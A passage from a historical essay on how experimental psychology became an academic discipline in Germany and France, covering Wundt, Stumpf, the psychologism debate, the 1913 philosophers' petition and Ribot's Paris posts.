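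Under these rules, a study could continue after the students who started it had left. Ben-David and Collins thought that research continues when people can inherit a position, but at Leipzig some of the continuity came from the way Wundt ran the laboratory.

Wundt's history also lists the posts his former assistants held in 1909. James McKeen Cattell was a professor at Columbia University in New York, August Kirschmann at Toronto and Friedrich Kiesow at Turin. The three with permanent posts at other German-speaking universities were Ernst Dürr, at Bern, and Oswald Külpe and Ernst Meumann, who held chairs of philosophy in the German Empire. Experimental psychology had its own posts in America, but in Germany a Leipzig assistant could practise it as a professor only if a faculty accepted him as a philosopher.

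### What the laboratories had to spend

In its first years the Leipzig institute had between 600 and 900 marks a year for instruments. By 1909 it had 2,000, not counting heating, gas, electricity and salaries. Wundt admitted that even this was enough only because members paid for equipment needed solely for their own experiments. He gave the library his journals, and from 1891 to 1894 he paid a second assistant with his own money.

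Others had less to start with. Müller took his chair in 1881 but received no university funds until after 1891, although contemporaries ranked his laboratory second only to Leipzig's for research. Külpe founded the Würzburg institute in 1896, three years after his appointment. At Freiburg, Hugo Münsterberg set up his first laboratory in his flat. *Windelband in Straßburg* describes state support for psychology as meagre throughout, with private money paying for some laboratories partly or entirely. Some laboratories were only collections of apparatus for lectures.

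At several universities the natural sciences left the philosophical faculty to form a separate one. Psychologists' requests for apparatus then went before professors of history and languages, who were used to much smaller sums. Some of them thought a laboratory did not belong in their faculty. Strasbourg split its faculty this way in 1875 and had no psychological institute until 1909, when it put a specialist in medieval philosophy and a specialist in ethics in charge. The split may explain the delay, but so may Windelband, who taught philosophy there for two decades and came to dislike such laboratories.

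### Stumpf's negotiations with the ministry

Experimental psychology sometimes met obstacles even when money was available. In 1893 the Prussian ministry offered Carl Stumpf a chair of philosophy in Berlin and a psychological institute with twice the budget of Wundt's. Berlin already had a dedicated experimenter in Ebbinghaus, but Dilthey opposed his promotion, writing that it would mean "a complete natural-scientific radicalisation of philosophy". Dilthey found Stumpf far more acceptable, and two years later he told a friend that he had arranged Stumpf's appointment himself.

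The notes in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* date the bargaining. The faculty made its recommendations on 13 July, and on 10 August Friedrich Althoff, the official in charge of university appointments, wrote to the finance minister. Dilthey, Althoff and Stumpf exchanged four letters between 10 and 15 October. On 20 October Stumpf turned down the institute and asked instead for a seminar to support his lectures with exercises and demonstrations. He did not rule out research for publication, but did not want it to be one of the seminar's main purposes. He thought that large-scale experimental research faced "objective difficulties" and that he could not follow "the example of Wundt and the Americans". He and Althoff signed an agreement on 12 December.

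The ministry was therefore willing to pay for a large research laboratory, but it offered the money with a philosophy chair, and the philosopher who won the chair did not want to run such a laboratory. Officials could finance experimental psychology only through whichever philosopher the faculty chose.

Stumpf soon changed his mind. He expanded the seminar into an institute in 1900, and between 1898 and 1913 he petitioned the ministry six times. After the First World War, Berlin's other scientific institutes kept their old budgets despite severe inflation. The psychologists received more, mainly because they had much larger premises to maintain. *Academic Politics* counts eleven psychologists who came out of Stumpf's institute in twenty-seven years. Five of them were doctoral students who became professors at German universities. That is a small number for a well-funded institute, but a better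 result inside Germany than Wundt had with his assistants.

### Four answers to the question of leaving philosophy

By the early twentieth century the psychologists had to decide whether they wanted to stay in philosophy at all. Kusch distinguishes four positions.

Ebbinghaus wanted psychology to be independent of philosophy. He argued in 1907 that it would advance only if people pursued it for its own sake, and that inside philosophy it would remain a "servant". He also thought the field had grown too large for anyone to do it justice while teaching and researching other parts of philosophy.

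Külpe proposed two psychologies. The experimental one was already a special science and should become a separate subject, while a philosophical one would examine its concepts and draw out its consequences for metaphysics. In a 1912 essay on psychology and medicine, he wanted chairs for the experimental science placed in medical faculties. He acknowledged in the same essay that the German ministries had not created such chairs because nobody had yet found a way to justify an independent psychology within the state's system of education. Moving psychology into medicine might have solved this problem, because the state needed doctors and regulated their training.

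Wundt agreed that psychology had become a special science but wanted it to stay in philosophy. His view changed slowly. In 1883 he called experimental psychology a part of philosophy, and in 1896 he said psychology was well on its way to independence. In 1913 he argued that the two fields depended on each other, since philosophers needed psychological research and psychologists needed philosophical training.

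Stumpf rejected any separation of psychology from philosophy. He conceded that some experiments were too specialised to count as philosophy, but he saw nothing unphilosophical in experiment itself, and he thought that psychology as a whole held the branches of philosophy together.

Whether a psychologist needed philosophy for his own work is a better guide to whether he wanted to stay in it than how much laboratory work he did. Ebbinghaus did not need philosophy and wanted to leave. Külpe wrote on logic and the theory of knowledge, and he kept a place for a philosophical psychology. Laboratory work does not explain the difference, because Wundt, who ran the largest laboratory, and Stumpf, who did few experiments himself, both wanted to stay.

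All four men also held philosophy chairs, and leaving philosophy would have been risky for their students. In 1913 experimenters held ten such chairs. If psychology had separated from philosophy without new funding, these chairs could have gone back to other philosophers, and the psychologists would have had no professorships.

### Psychology as an examination subject

Gundlach (2007), in *The two kinds of applied psychology*, traces the connection between the two subjects to Prussian state examinations. In 1824 Prussia required future grammar-school teachers to pass an examination that included psychology, and in 1826 it did the same for physicians. The requirement was meant to help teachers handle pupils and doctors handle patients. Gundlach points out that there were no psychological laboratories or university chairs of psychology at the time. Medicine dropped the requirement around 1860,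 but the teachers' examination spread to most other German states.

Somebody had to teach these students, and the ministries did not want to pay for new posts. Gundlach (2017), in *Wilhelm Windelband und die Psychologie*, argues that this is why philosophers taught psychology throughout the nineteenth century. The ministries had imposed the arrangement on the universities and their faculties through the examination rules. In his account, psychology had become a "miniature discipline" in the philosophical faculty (Gundlach 2012, *Germany*), and Wundt's laboratory joined it to the experimental work of the physiologists.

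Other historians support the first part of this account. *Local institutionalization, discontinuity, and German textbooks of psychology, 1816-1854* (2007) finds that psychology already had a local footing at German universities in those decades, and that its textbooks were used to train teachers. Greenwood (2015), in *Psychology in Germany*, gives the more familiar version, in which the discipline grew naturally out of a progressive university system that welcomed new subjects. The ministries Gundlach describes were much less welcoming and wanted psychology taught as cheaply as possible.

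If Gundlach is right, Wundt could build on an existing position, since a professor of philosophy already had a salary, an audience and an official duty to teach psychology. From 1866 the Prussian rules required every teaching candidate to know the main facts of empirical psychology, so a man who could demonstrate such facts had something to offer a faculty. This strengthens Dorothy Ross's suggestion that an experimental specialty gave a candidate an advantage, because it identifies a demand that existed before the first laboratory opened. It may also help explain why Germany came first, without reference to careers in physiology.

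But lecturing on psychology to future teachers was part of a philosopher's job. It had no training or career of its own, so it was not a role in Ben-David and Collins's sense. The examination also can't explain the timing, because philosophers had examined teachers in psychology for half a century before they set up laboratories. The best explanation for the experiments is still the physiologists' methods and reputation. This leaves the narrower claim that the founders gave an existing post new tasks.

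The examination also helps explain why the new tasks did not lead to new posts. The ministries already had the psychology lectures and examiner they wanted for training teachers, and they did not need a laboratory for that purpose.

### Independence through a diploma

Before 1914 psychologists often spoke of applying their science, but they expected teachers, lawyers and doctors to apply it. In 1913 Aloys Fischer, a Privatdozent in Munich, proposed the "psychological practitioner" as a new profession, but Gundlach knows of no discussion that followed.

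During the First World War, many psychologists worked for the German military, and afterwards industry, public offices and even trade unions asked for specialists. At a congress in Marburg in 1921, practitioners founded a union to keep out people without proper training and to prepare a recognised course of study.

Demand from employers did not yet produce university posts. In a 1930 reference work, Martha Schwitzky described the profession, warned of insecure employment and called the chances of an academic career extremely slight. Weber, Erdfelder and colleagues (2024) quote her warning in *Die Entwicklung des Psychologiestudiums in Deutschland* and report that, with one exception, Germany still had no chairs of psychology in 1936. At most universities, students could take psychology as a main subject only in combination with philosophy.

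The psychologists' society dropped the word "experimental" from its name at its 1929 meeting in Vienna. It also issued a public statement, cited in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, on the cultivation of psychology at German universities. Fifty years after the first experiments at Leipzig, psychologists still had to argue in public for their subject's place in the universities.

After the National Socialists came to power in 1933, the government dismissed psychologists it regarded as Jewish from state service, and the society pushed them out of its membership. The same government eventually gave psychology its independence because the army wanted psychologists. The army had hired more of them during rearmament, but it could not reliably tell which applicants had practical training. A doctorate did not guarantee such training, so recruiters used rules of thumb, such as trusting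 anyone who had taken his degree with Narziss Ach at Göttingen. Weber and colleagues attribute the solution to the converging interests of the army, working psychologists and the society's board.

The diploma regulations came into force on 1 April 1941. The ministry ordered every university in the enlarged Reich to set up at least one chair of psychology, separate from philosophy, and an institute with assistants, a laboratory and a library. Students took a preliminary and a final examination and completed three placements outside the university. They no longer needed a doctorate to qualify. The syllabus included applied psychology, diagnosis, the psychology of heredity, and "philosophy and world view". Psychiatrists objected to psychologists entering their field and had the word "medical" removed from the list of subjects.

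Ulfried Geuter's history of the profession under National Socialism explains why these rules mattered. Before 1941, a university that wanted a chair of psychology had to justify it separately, sometimes after a bitter dispute (*On the way to becoming an independent discipline*, 1992). Afterwards a state regulation created the need for chairs, because only universities with one could train psychologists. *The Diploma Examination Regulations and their consequences* (1992) adds that psychology now had legal backing for its autonomy and that its graduates entered the labour market for the first time as a state-recognised profession.

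Psychology became independent when the state needed psychologists, as it had long needed teachers and doctors. Külpe had been right in 1912 that this need was missing. The hybrid role was probably necessary for independence, since the laboratories had supplied much of the training and many of the teachers, but it had not been enough on its own in the previous sixty years.

In 1942 the government abolished the army's psychological service. Gundlach considers this lucky for the psychologists, because after the war they could tell the Allies that the Nazi government had detested them. Some philosophers tried after 1945 to keep psychology from remaining a separate subject, but by then several universities had already filled the new psychology chairs.

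## Psychologism and the philosophers' petition of 1913

In 1913, 107 teachers of philosophy in Germany, Austria and Switzerland signed a petition against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. They worried about the number of chairs left for other philosophers, but many had also spent years arguing against psychologism, the view that logic or the theory of knowledge rests on psychology. Kusch thinks that the disputes over chairs and over psychologism were one dispute, and that the case against psychologism owed much of its success to the struggle over chairs. Whether he is right depends partly on how good the arguments against psychologism were.

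### What the charge meant

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that logic, so far as it is a science, is a branch of psychology. In Germany, Theodor Lipps called logic "the physics of thought". On this view, a law of logic is a generalisation about how people reason. The principle of non-contradiction, that a claim and its denial cannot both be true, would mean that people cannot believe both at once.

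The philosopher Johann Eduard Erdmann introduced the word "psychologism" in 1866, but few people used it until Edmund Husserl attacked psychologism in 1900. Kusch examined about 200 German and Austrian texts that use the word and found no agreed definition, so the label is poor evidence of what someone believed. In these texts, 61 authors accused 139 people of psychologism, including 22 of the accusers. Rudolf Eisler complained as early as 1907 that one could no longer tell who was guilty of it.

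Husserl had studied mathematics before he turned to philosophy, and Brentano and Stumpf had been his teachers. He had once given a psychological account of numbers himself. In the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900), he compared the thinking mind to a calculating machine. The laws of physics explain how the machine arrives at a result, while the laws of arithmetic determine whether the result is right. A faulty machine that gives 5 for 2 + 2 follows the same physical laws as a working one. In the same way, a psychologist may explain why someone drew a conclusion without showing that it follows.

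### Three arguments and the replies

Husserl's argument from exactness runs as follows.

1. Psychological laws are vague, like rules about the weather.
2. If the laws of logic rested on psychological laws, they would be vague too.
3. Some laws of logic, such as the rules of the syllogism, are perfectly exact.
4. Those laws therefore do not rest on psychology.

The philosopher Moritz Schlick rejected the first premise in 1910. He argued that reasoning takes place in minds, so if logic is exact, one could equally conclude that some psychological laws are exact. He thought that all processes in nature and in the mind follow exact laws, and that only our knowledge of them is rough. Schlick was right that Husserl had assumed what he needed to prove.

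But Schlick's position has trouble explaining mistakes in reasoning. Husserl objected that if the rules of the syllogism were laws of thought, nobody could break them. Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch psychologist and philosopher, answered that people who reason badly have misunderstood or misremembered their premises. For example, someone who hears that all cats are animals and all dogs are animals might conclude that all cats are dogs. He may have taken the second statement to mean that all animals are dogs, in which case his conclusion follows. But one can explain away any error by supposing a suitable misreading. Heymans left it to his opponents to find a case that his answer could not cover.

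Husserl's argument from certainty is shorter.

1. People learn the laws of nature, including those of psychology, from observation, so these laws are never more than probable.
2. People know the laws of logic a priori, that is, without relying on observation, and know them with certainty.
3. The laws of logic are therefore not psychological laws.

Wilhelm Jerusalem, who was happy to be called a psychologicist, reversed this argument. He agreed that nobody knows a law of nature a priori. But he assumed that human thought is part of nature and that the laws of logic are therefore laws of nature, and he concluded that nobody knows them a priori either. Both arguments are valid and share a premise, so the choice between them depends on the premise they don't share. Husserl's was that we know the laws of logic a priori, and Jerusalem called it a dogma. He called his own a rule of method, which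 he would keep while it proved fruitful. Heymans suggested that logic seems certain because people test its laws every hour of their lives.

Husserl could reply that nobody can test the principle of non-contradiction the way one tests a law of physics, because counting an observation as evidence against a law already means accepting that the two cannot both be true. He argued on similar grounds that anyone who tries to justify logic from experience must either assume the principles they are trying to justify or keep appealing to further ones.

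This is a good reason to treat logic as a special case, but it does not explain how people become certain of it. Schlick found Husserl inconsistent on this point. Husserl denied that a feeling of self-evidence could guarantee a truth, yet he argued against the sceptics by asking how anyone could assert anything without trusting self-evidence.

The third argument is that psychologism is relativistic. Its main target was the logician Benno Erdmann, who held that the laws of logic are necessary only for human thought as it has been so far.

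1. If the laws of logic describe human thought, what is true depends on how the human species is made.
2. The same judgement could then be true for human beings and false for another species.
3. It is part of the meaning of "true" that no judgement is both true and false.
4. The laws of logic therefore do not describe human thought.

Jerusalem denied the second premise. He argued that two species with wholly different minds would not share any judgements for one to find true and the other false. This avoids the contradiction but makes it hard to say what the two species would disagree about.

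H. Aschkenasy gave a more careful defence in 1909. His relativist claims only that there might be a mind that human logic does not govern, not that there is a different truth somewhere. Aschkenasy argued that nobody can rule this out without using human logic to prove that human logic holds everywhere. The position is consistent, but it concedes a good deal to Husserl, who accepted that some creature might think illogically and denied only that this would affect what is true. Erdmann himself had replied in 1907 with similar caution. He wrote that human thinking had developed from simpler forms and might develop further, though he saw no reason to expect new laws of logic.

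None of the three arguments was decisive when Husserl published it. The argument from exactness is the weakest. The other two were serious objections to reducing logic to a description of what people happen to think, but they had less force against Wundt, who held that logic studies how people must think to gain knowledge.

### Why Frege was less heard

Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at Jena, had made nearly all of Husserl's points in 1884 and 1893, but German philosophers took much less notice of him. Kusch gives several reasons. Many philosophers distrusted the new mathematical logic as much as psychology. Jena was small and out of the way. Frege spent fourteen pages of his 1893 book on psychological logic, mocked a single opponent in them and named no philosophical allies, whereas Husserl devoted a whole volume to the subject, praised the men he criticised and associated himself with Kant.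 Husserl also complained in a footnote that the best scientific energy in philosophy was going into psychology, and philosophers worried about the spread of psychology laboratories had reason to agree.

### The chairs

Max Frischeisen-Köhler, a philosopher, published a count of the full professorships of philosophy in Germany in 1913.

| Year | All chairs of philosophy | Held by experimental psychologists | Psychologists' share | Held by others |
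|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 39 | 3 | 7.7% | 36 |
| 1900 | 42 | 6 | 14.3% | 36 |
| 1913 | 44 | 10 | 22.7% | 34 |

The psychologists' share had tripled in twenty-one years, which explains the alarm. But the other philosophers had lost only two chairs overall, and none before 1900. Their real grievance was that they had gained no chairs while, by their own account, more and more students wanted to study philosophy. The losses were also uneven across universities. Each university had about two chairs, so a faculty that gave one to an experimenter could leave a single professor to teach logic, ethics, metaphysics and the history of philosophy.

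Complaints about psychologists in philosophy chairs were much older than these figures. In 1876 Wilhelm Windelband, Wundt's successor at Zurich, used his inaugural lecture to ask whether the time had come for separate chairs of psychology. He was sympathetic to the subject, and thought that philosophers needed its results and that it could supply them only if it was independent. By 1909 he was joking that a man had once seemed nearly fit for a philosophy chair as soon as he had learned to press electric buttons methodically. Alois Riehl, a follower of Kant, told Dilthey in 1895 that philosophers had a duty to resist, since the psychophysicists were taking one chair after another.

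### Drawing the boundary

Kusch calls the men who wanted experimental psychology out of philosophy chairs "pure philosophers". They disagreed about most things, including what should replace it.

Dilthey set out his alternative in lectures of 1894. The psychology he called explanatory builds mental life out of a few assumed elements, as a physicist builds bodies out of atoms, and he complained that its hypotheses could never be settled. He wanted a descriptive psychology that would start from experience as a connected whole and give the study of history, law and literature a firm basis. Ebbinghaus published a forty-five-page reply in 1896. He argued that any psychology, including Dilthey's, must assume processes that nobody observes directly, and that experiments had made such assumptions much easier to check. He also asked why historians should demand more certainty from psychology than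 they could achieve themselves.

Windelband redrew the boundary between the natural sciences and the humanities by classifying disciplines according to their aims. Some look for general laws and others describe particular events. Psychologists seek laws, so he placed them with physicists rather than historians, although their subject is the mind. This undercut Wundt's claim that psychology mediated between the two groups. But the scheme does not settle where psychology belongs in a university, since a professor of philosophy may look for general principles too.

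Husserl had the most to offer the psychologists. In 1911 he compared their experiments to social statistics, which can reveal valuable regularities but cannot explain them without a prior study of society. He meant phenomenology, his method of describing what is essential to experiences such as perceiving or judging, to be the corresponding study of the mind. August Messer, a psychologist of Külpe's school, replied that describing experience was simply the most basic part of psychology. Husserl could not accept this friendly reading, because it would have made the foundation of his philosophy a branch of psychology and exposed him to his own charge of psychologism.

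### Marburg and the petition

The immediate cause of the petition was a dispute at Marburg, where Hermann Cohen and Paul Natorp led one of the main schools of neo-Kantians, the philosophers who had revived Kant's theory of knowledge. In 1908 the faculty created an additional professorship below the rank of chair and tried to give it to an experimental psychologist. The ministry refused repeatedly over the next three years because it intended the post for historical and systematic philosophy. Cohen and Natorp proposed Ernst Cassirer, a philosopher of their own school, but the faculty rejected him.

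Cohen retired in June 1912. The faculty put two experimental psychologists at the top of its list for his chair, and one of them, Erich Jaensch, got the post that autumn. Students protested without effect. Natorp then complained in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a national newspaper, that a philosophy chair had again gone to a special science and that the Marburg School was in effect destroyed.

Natorp's second complaint had little to do with psychology, since appointing a philosopher from a rival school would also have ended Marburg's succession. His first complaint was better founded. The published figures may even have understated the problem, because Jaensch is not among the ten psychologists whom Kusch names as holding chairs in 1913.

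In 1911 Husserl suggested to Natorp that they form a kind of "professors' union" against experimental psychology. The two later drafted a statement with Windelband, Riehl, Heinrich Rickert and Rudolf Eucken, collected signatures and sent it to every German-language university and ministry of education.

The signatories began by praising the advance of experimental psychology, which they called "highly gratifying" in the translation that Ash (1980) gives in *Wilhelm Wundt and Oswald Külpe on the institutional status of psychology*. They said the field had grown so large that it needed a scholar's full energy, yet governments had put psychologists into philosophy chairs instead of creating chairs for psychology. This had been unavoidable at first, they argued, but now harmed both subjects. It harmed philosophy more, because students wanted guidance on worldview and the conduct of life, and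 there were fewer professors to give it. The signatories therefore asked that psychology receive its own professorships, and that universities create a new chair of philosophy wherever a psychologist held an existing one.

Külpe and Hugo Münsterberg, both experimental psychologists, had also called for separate chairs and suggested that no one could cope with both subjects, so some psychologists shared the petitioners' main premise. The petitioners wanted ministries to stop appointing psychologists to philosophy chairs and to create new chairs for psychology. Doing both would have left nobody worse off, but the first cost nothing and the second needed new money. If officials did only the first, young psychologists would have almost no chairs open to them.

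### The replies

Wundt, who was eighty, answered with a short book, *Psychology Struggling for Survival*. He doubted that all the signatories cared about psychology's welfare, and quoted the remark about electric buttons without naming Windelband. He also noticed that they spoke only of experimental psychology, as if his own studies of language, myth and custom did not exist. He suspected that they saw experimenters as artisans who did not belong among philosophers.

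Wundt spent more of the book on his former student Külpe, who wanted experimental psychology to move to the medical faculties. By Wundt's count, nearly half of all psychological writing extended into metaphysics or the theory of knowledge, and he argued that psychologists who left philosophy would become mere technicians. He made fun of the complaint about overwork, which he said had started with schoolchildren, and predicted that psychologists who broke away would soon complain of unemployment. He proposed three philosophy chairs at each of the larger universities, one of them for psychology, and wanted faculties to refuse the Habilitation to anyone who was only an experimenter.

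Rickert seized on that last proposal in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, writing that Wundt too wanted to keep narrow specialists out of philosophy chairs. This was fair, but Wundt would have admitted anyone competent in both fields, whereas the petitioners doubted that one person could be.

Karl Marbe, a former student of Wundt, used statistics to attack the signatories' competence, comparing the full professors who had signed with those who had not.

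| Marbe's count of full professors | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all full professors | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Had published on modern psychology | 7% | 51% |
| Had taught psychology in the last ten years | 25% | 43% |

Marbe concluded that the signatories were a minority and knew less about psychology than their colleagues. The philosopher Paul Hensel asked whether anyone would expect cuneiform signatures on a judges' petition against appointing Assyriologists as judges. Moritz Geiger, a follower of Husserl, made the same point more soberly, saying that of course the psychologists had not signed, because they benefited from the existing arrangement.

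Hensel and Geiger were right about the comparison, because the professors who did not sign included the psychologists themselves and so were bound to have published more psychology. The 40.9 percent has the same problem, since it counts psychologists among the professors who could have signed. If psychologists held 22.7 percent of the chairs in all three countries, as they did in Germany, and none of them signed, then 40.9 out of every 77.3 other professors did, or about 53 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, since Rickert said that some experimenters supported the petition, but Marbe's numbers are compatible with a small majority among the philosophers who were not psychologists.

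Geiger's other argument was weaker. He said that a science can make progress without its own professors, and gave the example of Galileo, whose opponents held the university chairs. By that reasoning, philosophy did not need the chairs either.

The historian Karl Lamprecht, a colleague of Wundt at Leipzig, also joined the dispute. He feared that the humanities would come under the influence of metaphysical systems if psychology left philosophy. The philosopher Georg Simmel replied that he had followed experimental psychology for twenty-five years and, apart from Fechner's law and a few chance contacts, could not name a result that mattered to philosophy. He added that students who did not find philosophy at the universities would turn to mysticism, socialism or a misunderstood Nietzsche.

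### Role purification

Kusch calls the philosophers' campaign "role purification". Experimental psychologists had blurred the philosopher's role, and the pure philosophers tried to restore it by expelling them. He saw combating psychologism and arguing for separate roles as the same project.

There is good evidence that the dispute over psychologism and the petition were connected. Of the eighty texts in Kusch's sample with accusations of psychologism, fifty-three date from 1902 to 1914, and accusations were most frequent around the time of the petition. All the men who drafted it had their own reasons for wanting psychology kept apart from philosophy. Husserl also had a personal stake, since G. E. Müller did his best to slow his career at Göttingen. Opposing psychologism could also win a philosopher a patron. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* cites a report that Dilthey, who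 had helped keep Ebbinghaus out of a Berlin chair, recommended Husserl to the Prussian ministry after reading the *Logical Investigations* in 1901.

The timing is less conclusive than it seems, since accusations would have multiplied after 1900 anyway because Husserl's book was widely read. The accusers also targeted Husserl and his followers most often, ahead of the schools of Wundt and Brentano, so experimenters were not their main target. Kusch attributes this to competition among the pure philosophers. Each school offered its own replacement for experimental psychology, and calling a rival psychologistic meant saying that he offered no defence against it. This explanation is plausible, but it is difficult to refute because it covers attacks on both psychologists and their enemies.

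The petition does not mention psychologism. Its drafters argued from workload, student demand and the need for guidance on life. They may have left psychologism out because they could not agree on what it was, but the omission counts against treating the petition and the campaign against psychologism as one.

Even if Kusch is entirely right about the motives, most philosophers would answer that a motive cannot make a valid argument invalid. Someone who argues against psychologism to win a chair has still refuted it if his argument is valid and its premises are true. Philosophers could add that Frege and Husserl insisted on this distinction between something's being true and people's taking it to be true. They could also point to Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, who took up Frege's criticism in Britain, where there were too few experimental psychologists to threaten anyone's chair.

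Kusch can accept the point about validity, because he is asking why the arguments persuaded people. Between 1901 and 1920 critics disputed every main step of Husserl's case, but later philosophers treated the case as closed and forgot most of those critics. If the dispute ended because circumstances changed and not because someone answered the objections, the later consensus is poor evidence that Husserl was right, though it is no evidence that he was wrong.

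The arguments then have to be judged on their merits, and some recent philosophers have reopened them with views that have little to do with who held a chair in 1913. Susan Haack defends a weak psychologism on which logic prescribes how people should think. Brian Ellis treats the laws of logic as laws of an ideally rational thinker, much as physicists describe idealised bodies. His version avoids the argument from exactness, since an idealised law can be exact even if no actual person follows it perfectly. W. V. Quine treated the theory of knowledge as part of psychology and dismissed the worry about circularity, because he thought philosophers should no longer hope to deduce science from observation.

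The motive matters more for the step from the argument about psychologism to the demand about university posts. Even if logic is not a branch of psychology, it does not follow that psychologists should be kept out of chairs of philosophy. Historians of philosophy do not discover laws of logic either, and nobody proposed to exclude them. Philosophers had also lectured on psychology for as long as the German examinations for teachers had required it. The role the pure philosophers wanted to restore was therefore narrower than the one most German professors of philosophy had filled.

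### After 1914

When war broke out in August 1914, German professors largely stopped attacking one another, and the quarrel over the petition lapsed. Philosophers gave patriotic lectures, while psychologists tested and trained soldiers. Kusch argues that this division of labour separated the two groups more effectively than any petition.

The mood of the Weimar Republic, the German state founded after the defeat, then favored phenomenology. Many educated Germans now distrusted science and admired writers who put life and intuition above reason. Max Scheler, a popular lecturer and writer, presented phenomenology as the philosophy that suited this mood. In 1922 he wrote that philosophers had in principle overcome psychologism, and he credited Husserl. As phenomenology became the leading school, Scheler's account became standard in Germany.

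Experimental psychologists, meanwhile, won no more philosophy chairs and lost those at Bonn and Breslau to pure philosophers. Their new posts were mostly in applied psychology. By 1931 there were six full professorships of psychology, most of them at technical universities and commercial academies, which may be why a count for 1936 includes only one chair. Marbe, who had defended psychology's place in philosophy, now studied advertising and accidents and devised aptitude tests for train conductors and dentists.

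The psychologists who stayed in philosophy moved closer to their old opponents. Felix Krüger, Wundt's successor at Leipzig, declared in 1924 that Dilthey's criticism of experimental method had been correct. When Wolfgang Köhler became professor of philosophy and head of the psychological institute in Berlin in 1922, the pure philosophers did not object.

Accusations of psychologism and attacks on experimental psychology thus faded together, as Kusch's thesis predicts. But they would also have faded together if the war and the change of mood had ended each separately. In 1930 it was the psychologists who petitioned the ministries for separate full professorships of philosophy, psychology and education at every university. They conceded that no one person could teach both philosophy and psychology.

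## Why France and Britain took other paths

German philosophers petitioned the ministries in 1913 because experimental psychologists held ten of their chairs. Philosophers in France and Britain had no such grievance. The French government had created a few posts for psychologists, mostly outside the philosophy chairs, and British universities had created even fewer. Yet researchers in both countries had taken part in the early work, and French publications on the subject grew faster than German ones in the last decades of the nineteenth century.

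Ben-David and Collins explained the difference mainly by who studied the mind. They thought that in France and Britain this was usually an amateur or a man of letters with several interests, who left no post that a student could hope to fill when he died. This explanation uses only one of their three conditions, that philosophy and physiology both offer regular academic posts.

Britain around 1870 hardly met that condition. It had few posts in either field, and Oxford and Cambridge appointed their first separate professors of physiology only in the early 1880s. A young British physiologist was in much the same position as a German one in the 1850s, with new posts opening. By Ben-David and Collins's reasoning, we would expect him to stay in physiology and study the senses there.

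France is harder for the theory to explain because it had a well-organised career in philosophy. Each of its fifteen or so faculties of letters had a chair of philosophy, and the state secondary schools, the lycées, employed philosophy teachers. The theory can explain France only through its other two conditions, which require that posts be easier to win in philosophy than in physiology and that physiology have the higher standing.

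### The French examination in philosophy

Théodule Ribot, who introduced the new psychology to French readers, entered philosophy by the usual route. *Le fondateur de la psychologie "scientifique" française* (Nicolas and Murray, 2000) traces his career through his letters and the state archives. In 1862 he won a place on his second attempt at the École Normale Supérieure, the Paris college that trained the country's leading teachers. He then had to pass the agrégation, a national competition for permanent posts in the lycées. In 1865 he was one of 28 candidates in philosophy and reached the oral examination, but failed it. He passed the next year, ranked last of the five successful candidates.

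In 1866, the written papers for the philosophy agrégation were an essay on the will and a comparison of Plato's God with Aristotle's. In the orals, one candidate had to show how the old physical proofs of God's existence could be reconciled with the progress of science. A physiologist with a medical degree had almost no chance in such a competition. The medical faculties had their own agrégation, but it didn't help anyone get a post in philosophy.

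Wundt had no formal training in philosophy, but he could become a professor of it because a faculty and a ministry wanted him. In France, philosophy chairs usually went to men who had passed the philosophers' examinations, so a physiologist could not compete for them even if there were plenty of openings. The competition condition was therefore not met in France, for a reason that a count of chairs and candidates would not show.

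The status condition also looks weak. According to Nicolas and Murray, the philosophy agrégation was the most prestigious one open to students of letters. Candidates had to know the doctrines of Victor Cousin, whose followers called themselves spiritualists and taught that the mind is an immaterial soul. Critics such as the writer Hippolyte Taine had damaged the school's reputation by the 1860s, but its members still set the examinations and held the chairs.

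Where neither condition holds, we would expect physiologists to stay in physiology and philosophers at most to read their results. This is roughly what happened for about fifteen years. Ribot stopped teaching in 1872, published books on English and German psychology, and in 1876 founded the *Revue philosophique*, a monthly journal that reported on foreign research, but he ran no experiments. He resembles the man of letters in Ben-David and Collins's account, except that he had trained for an academic career and left it by choice.

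### Three posts in Paris

In 1880 Ribot asked about teaching the new psychology at the École Pratique des Hautes Études, a state research school outside the university. His contacts told him that the school had no room because it had to found a third section of archaeology and three chairs of Coptic. The next year the education minister, the physiologist Paul Bert, created a post there in the history of psychological doctrines, but he gave it to an old friend, Jules Soury.

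In 1885 Louis Liard, the official in charge of higher education, set up a course in experimental psychology for Ribot at the Sorbonne. Ribot had not asked for it, and the professors had no opportunity to block it. He agreed to give one lecture a week on condition that he did not have to examine anyone. In 1887 he reported that only seven or eight of his listeners belonged to the university and that half were foreigners. These listeners could spread his ideas, but few were likely to become professors of psychology in France.

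The creation of Ribot's chair in 1888 caused a public fight. The Collège de France, a state institution that offers public lectures but no degrees, voted 19 to 9 to turn a chair of natural law into one of experimental and comparative psychology. It then voted 20 to 8 for Ribot over the spiritualist philosopher Henri Joly. The minister also had to consult the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, which ranked Joly first, but he followed the Collège and appointed Ribot.

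A laboratory followed in 1889, so that within four years the government had created three positions.

| Position | Created | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Course at the Sorbonne | 1885 | Ribot; Pierre Janet from about 1898; Georges Dumas from 1902 |
| Chair at the Collège de France | 1888 | Ribot; Janet from 1902 |
| Directorship of the Sorbonne laboratory | 1889 | Henry Beaunis; Alfred Binet from about 1894; later Henri Piéron |

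Janet and Dumas were both students of Ribot, so French psychologists did inherit positions. But a candidate who missed one of these posts had almost nowhere else to go. Binet, now famous for the first intelligence test, never held a French chair, although a biographical entry from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science lists a law degree, work at a Paris hospital and a doctorate on the nervous system of insects. His collaborator Victor Henri had visited the German laboratories and reported on them in 1893. Henri left for a physiology laboratory in 1898 because no French university had a post for a doctor in experimental psychology (Nicolas, Barnes and Murray, 2015, *A French description of German psychology laboratories in 1893 by Victor Henri*). The provinces offered little more. Benjamin Bourdon opened a laboratory at Rennes in 1896, and Marcel Foucault, a professor of philosophy,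 opened one at Montpellier in 1906.

State centralisation explains both how quickly these posts appeared and why there were so few. A single official could overrule the Sorbonne's professors. But a French psychologist had only one government to ask, whereas Wundt could use an offer from Breslau, in Prussia, to get Saxony's government to recognise his institute. Ben-David's later book, which describes universities competing for scholars, therefore fits France better than the 1966 article does.

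### The physiologist who did move

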